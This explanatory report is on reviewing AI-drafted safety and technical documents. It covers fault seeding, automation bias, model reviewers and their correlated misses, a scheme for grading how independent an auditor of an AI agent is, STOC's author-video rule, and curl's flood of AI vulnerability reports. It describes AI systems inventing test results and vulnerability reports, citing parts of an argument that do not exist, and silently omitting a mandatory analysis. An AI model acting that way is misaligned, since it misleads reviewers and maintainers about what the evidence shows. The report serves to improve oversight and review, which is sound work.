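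The reviewer should choose the sample at random, and only after the author has submitted the document, so that the author can't prepare the items likely to come up. It's better to check every item that the main safety claim depends on and sample only the rest, because a random sample can easily miss a single important item. If one test result out of 214 is invented, and it is the one for the alarm, a random sample of 20 has only a 9% chance of including it.

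A reviewer who finds one invented item, such as a test result that nobody obtained, should change the review plan, because the author may have invented others. The reviewer can then return the document or check all of it. An honest typing error gives little reason to doubt the rest.

### Planting faults

Reviewers can use sampling to estimate how much is wrong with a document, and fault seeding to estimate how much they missed. In fault seeding, someone plants known faults in a copy of the document, and the reviewers look for faults without knowing which ones are planted.

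Suppose the organizer plants 20 faults, and the reviewers find 12 of them (60%) along with 6 real faults. If they find real faults at the same rate, those 6 are 60% of the total, so the document had about 10 real faults and about 4 remain.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Reviewers who find 12 out of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate between 36% and 81%. That uncertainty alone means the number of remaining faults could range from about 1 to about 11.

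A bigger danger is that the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. If the reviewers found 60% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, the 6 real faults they found would be out of 20, and 14 would remain. An organizer who plants only nonexistent references and clauses will overestimate the reviewers' success rate, because a search exposes them. A useful set would also include a real clause cited for the wrong point, a specification that omits one condition, and a test at a flow rate that no patient needs. The organizer should calculate the success rate separately for each kind of fault, and must keep a list of the planted faults so that none ends up in the final document.

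Seeding documents with known defects also works for testing automated reviewers. OverclaimBench used planted defects, and even agents that had accessed every file missed about a third of them. Including sound passages shows how often a reviewer raises a false alarm.

### What human reviewers miss

People tend to check less carefully when a machine has already given them an answer, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

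These percentages won't carry over to reviewing a hazard analysis, which is a different task from rating an image. But the experiment suggests having reviewers write down the hazards they expect before they open the model's list.

Reviewers also miss fabrications in technical documents. Panels of volunteers missed nearly two-thirds of the altered agent logs in the *Hearsay* experiment, and expert reviewers at NeurIPS let invented references through. Length makes careful review harder. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention an air traffic control safety case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They cite earlier work warning that the effort of finding the argument in such a document can lead reviewers to comment on its presentation instead. Reviewers who do this may find little wrong with a model's draft, because its presentation is usually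 excellent.

A reviewer can also find a serious fault and still report none. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tested a tool that drafts parts of applications to try a new drug in people. An experienced regulatory writer graded its drafts for two past applications by the drug company Takeda. The study defined a critical error in advance as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets the drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. One of its two examples was leaving out a mandatory analysis of the doses used in the studies. The drafts left out that analysis every time, but the paper reports no critical errors.

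The scores also show that a sentence-by-sentence check would miss omissions. The drafts scored above 89% for correctness in every part, but only 32% and 59% for completeness in the toxicology summaries, which cover the drug's harmful effects.

### Models as reviewers

Language models are natural candidates for reviewing long safety cases because they don't get tired. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases, including one for the generic infusion pump. Each model judged each case on four criteria: whether a reader can understand the argument, whether it follows the rules of its notation, whether it says enough, and whether it withstands criticism. They used three styles of prompt and ran each five times, which produced 960 reviews.

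The models disagreed about individual cases, although their average scores all fell between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect). Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, so it may overstate how far apart the models were. Even so, a manufacturer could not have relied on one model's score to predict another's.

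Some of the comments were useful. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim to have dealt with over-infusion, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Other comments referred to parts of the argument that didn't exist. The models also failed to list all the duplicated labels when prompted to, though a few lines of ordinary code would find them all.

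The study can't show how many of the faults the models caught, because nobody had a full list of the faults in these cases. Instead, one of the researchers rated all the reviews for usefulness and accuracy. Seeding the cases with known faults would supply that list. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but a test of how helpful a review sounds would not show how much better.

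When the writer and the reviewer are the same model, the review may add very little. Suppose that a model misses 10% of the faults in its own work and a second reviewer also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the general rule. For two reviewers who each miss a share p of the faults, it becomes

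`share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)`

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of the faults. At 1, they miss the same 10%, and the second review was a waste of time.

Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. A panel of n reviewers is worth only

`n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)`

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no panel is ever worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier study in which nine model judges from seven families carried roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored generated text and did not audit anything, so the figure is only a hint. But it suggests that buying models from several vendors falls well short of independence.

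People make correlated mistakes too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some inputs are hard to handle. A human reviewer is therefore not fully independent of a model either.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not, and look at who employs and pays whom. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales:

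| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the two systems share? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The operator or provider of the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the record to a signed log with outside witnesses |
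| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained model, and a check by fixed rules | Only someone who can defeat the secure hardware that produced the records |

An audit's grade is the lowest of its three grades. The audit gets a 0 if the auditor runs the manufacturer's own model on the agent's own account of its work, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. An auditor that doesn't disclose its model can't score above 1 on the second scale. A named person, never an AI system, has to sign the opinion.

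The paper calculates that an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that left a trace in the logs. This figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, and it assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values for these assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

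The same calculations show that the lowest grade can be misleading. An internal team with a different kind of checker and very secure evidence has a lowest grade of 1, while an audit with a 2 on every scale has a lowest grade of 2. Yet in the model, the internal team catches more in the worst case, 51.6% against 45.8%. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also want reports to state an auditor's detection rate and false-alarm rate together, wherever someone has measured them. An auditor can detect every fault by flagging everything, and in the journal example, false alarms outnumbered the real cases even at a low false-alarm rate. Seeded documents are an obvious way to measure both rates.

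An audit can be independent and have secure records but still be irrelevant. The paper acknowledges that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

### Videos and limits at STOC

For its 2027 edition, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video in which an author explains the paper, as a check on the authors' understanding. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The conference also allows each author at most five submissions, prints the authors' names and makes the papers public. Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but must say how they used them.

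STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. A model may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper with no video by 16 November 2026 counts as withdrawn.

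A recorded talk is a weaker check than questioning, because the author can rehearse a script that a model wrote and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step holds. The rule can also penalize a correct paper whose author explains it badly. But watching the talks takes reviewers little time. If the committee's 99 members shared out 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take about seven hours per member.

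That was the number of papers on STOC's public list in November 2026, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions exceeded the expected range despite the limit of five, though there might have been even more without it. The final number may be lower, because some authors may not have sent a video. Decisions are due in February 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether the videos helped.

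Other conferences also limit the demands on their reviewers' time. ICLR, a large AI conference, now accepts at most 20 papers from any author and only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in the field. STOC's organizers report that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. These rules limit how many papers reviewers must read, but they don't help reviewers tell whether a paper is sound.

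### How curl's problem changed

Curl's maintainers received many invented vulnerability reports in 2025. Stenberg (2025), curl's lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that three or four reports arrived each week. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually occupied several of the security team's seven members. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports and left HackerOne, the website that had handled them.

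The curl project returned to HackerOne in March but no longer offered rewards for reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, says that reports came about twice as often as in 2025 but were mostly very good. Some 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI reports became common. By October, Stenberg considered the invented reports practically gone.

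Ending the rewards may have driven away people who submitted reports without reading them. But better models probably explain much of the improvement, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

curl's maintainers now receive too many accurate reports. They closed the project to vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days. Since 26 October, the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help, and kept only the serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls this part of a "survival strategy" and accepts that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly earlier.

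The reports that remain can still claim more than their evidence supports. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl what it described as 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report's proposed fix would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. The 36 ordinary bugs are closer to hollow evidence. They are real, and reviewers can confirm them by rerunning the supplied demonstration, but they don't show that an attacker could harm anyone. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains the low confirmation rate.

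Another 25 findings from the same service arrived in the first week of December. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, writes that the team has put them off until after its next release, with which it already has 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026), Stenberg suspects that some people who propose changes to curl's code paste in a model's long explanation because they don't understand the change themselves. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

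### Whether checking costs more than drafting saved

If a model drafts a document in an afternoon and experts then spend weeks checking it, the model may not have saved any time. Eser and colleagues give figures for the drafting time. Takeda's writers estimated from experience that summaries like those in the study take about 100 hours to draft by hand. The tool produced them in 3.7 hours for one application and 2.6 for the other. The tool's maker co-wrote the study, but even if drafting by hand took half as long as estimated, the tool would still save a lot of drafting time.

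The study measured drafting time and quality, but not how long a person would need to repair the drafts. By its figures, checking and repairs could take about 96 hours before they used up the time the tool saved. If the summaries for one application contained 600 statements, and comparing each with its source took five minutes, checking them all would take 50 hours and checking a random sample of 59 would take about five. A quick comparison of the draft with a list of required contents would find the missing dose analysis, which neither of those checks would. The drafts were also three to five times too long, so reading them would take up part of the time saved in writing.

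Documents written by people need checking too, so only the extra checking is a drawback of using a model. Once a team has built a program that looks up every reference and reruns every software test overnight, they can reuse it on the next document.

The objection is stronger when one party saves time and another does the checking. Someone can produce a vulnerability report with a prompt or two, while curl's maintainers spend hours or days checking it. STOC's video moves some of the work back to the author, as does a working demonstration of a bug. A regulator could do the same by requiring a quoted passage for every citation, a script that reruns every software test, and the digest of the tested version. Someone who did the work can supply these easily, and a reviewer can use them to check a claim in minutes.

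Such attachments cannot show that a hazard analysis is complete. It may take less work to have engineers write the analysis and a model look for gaps, since each gap it suggests takes only a few minutes to confirm or dismiss.
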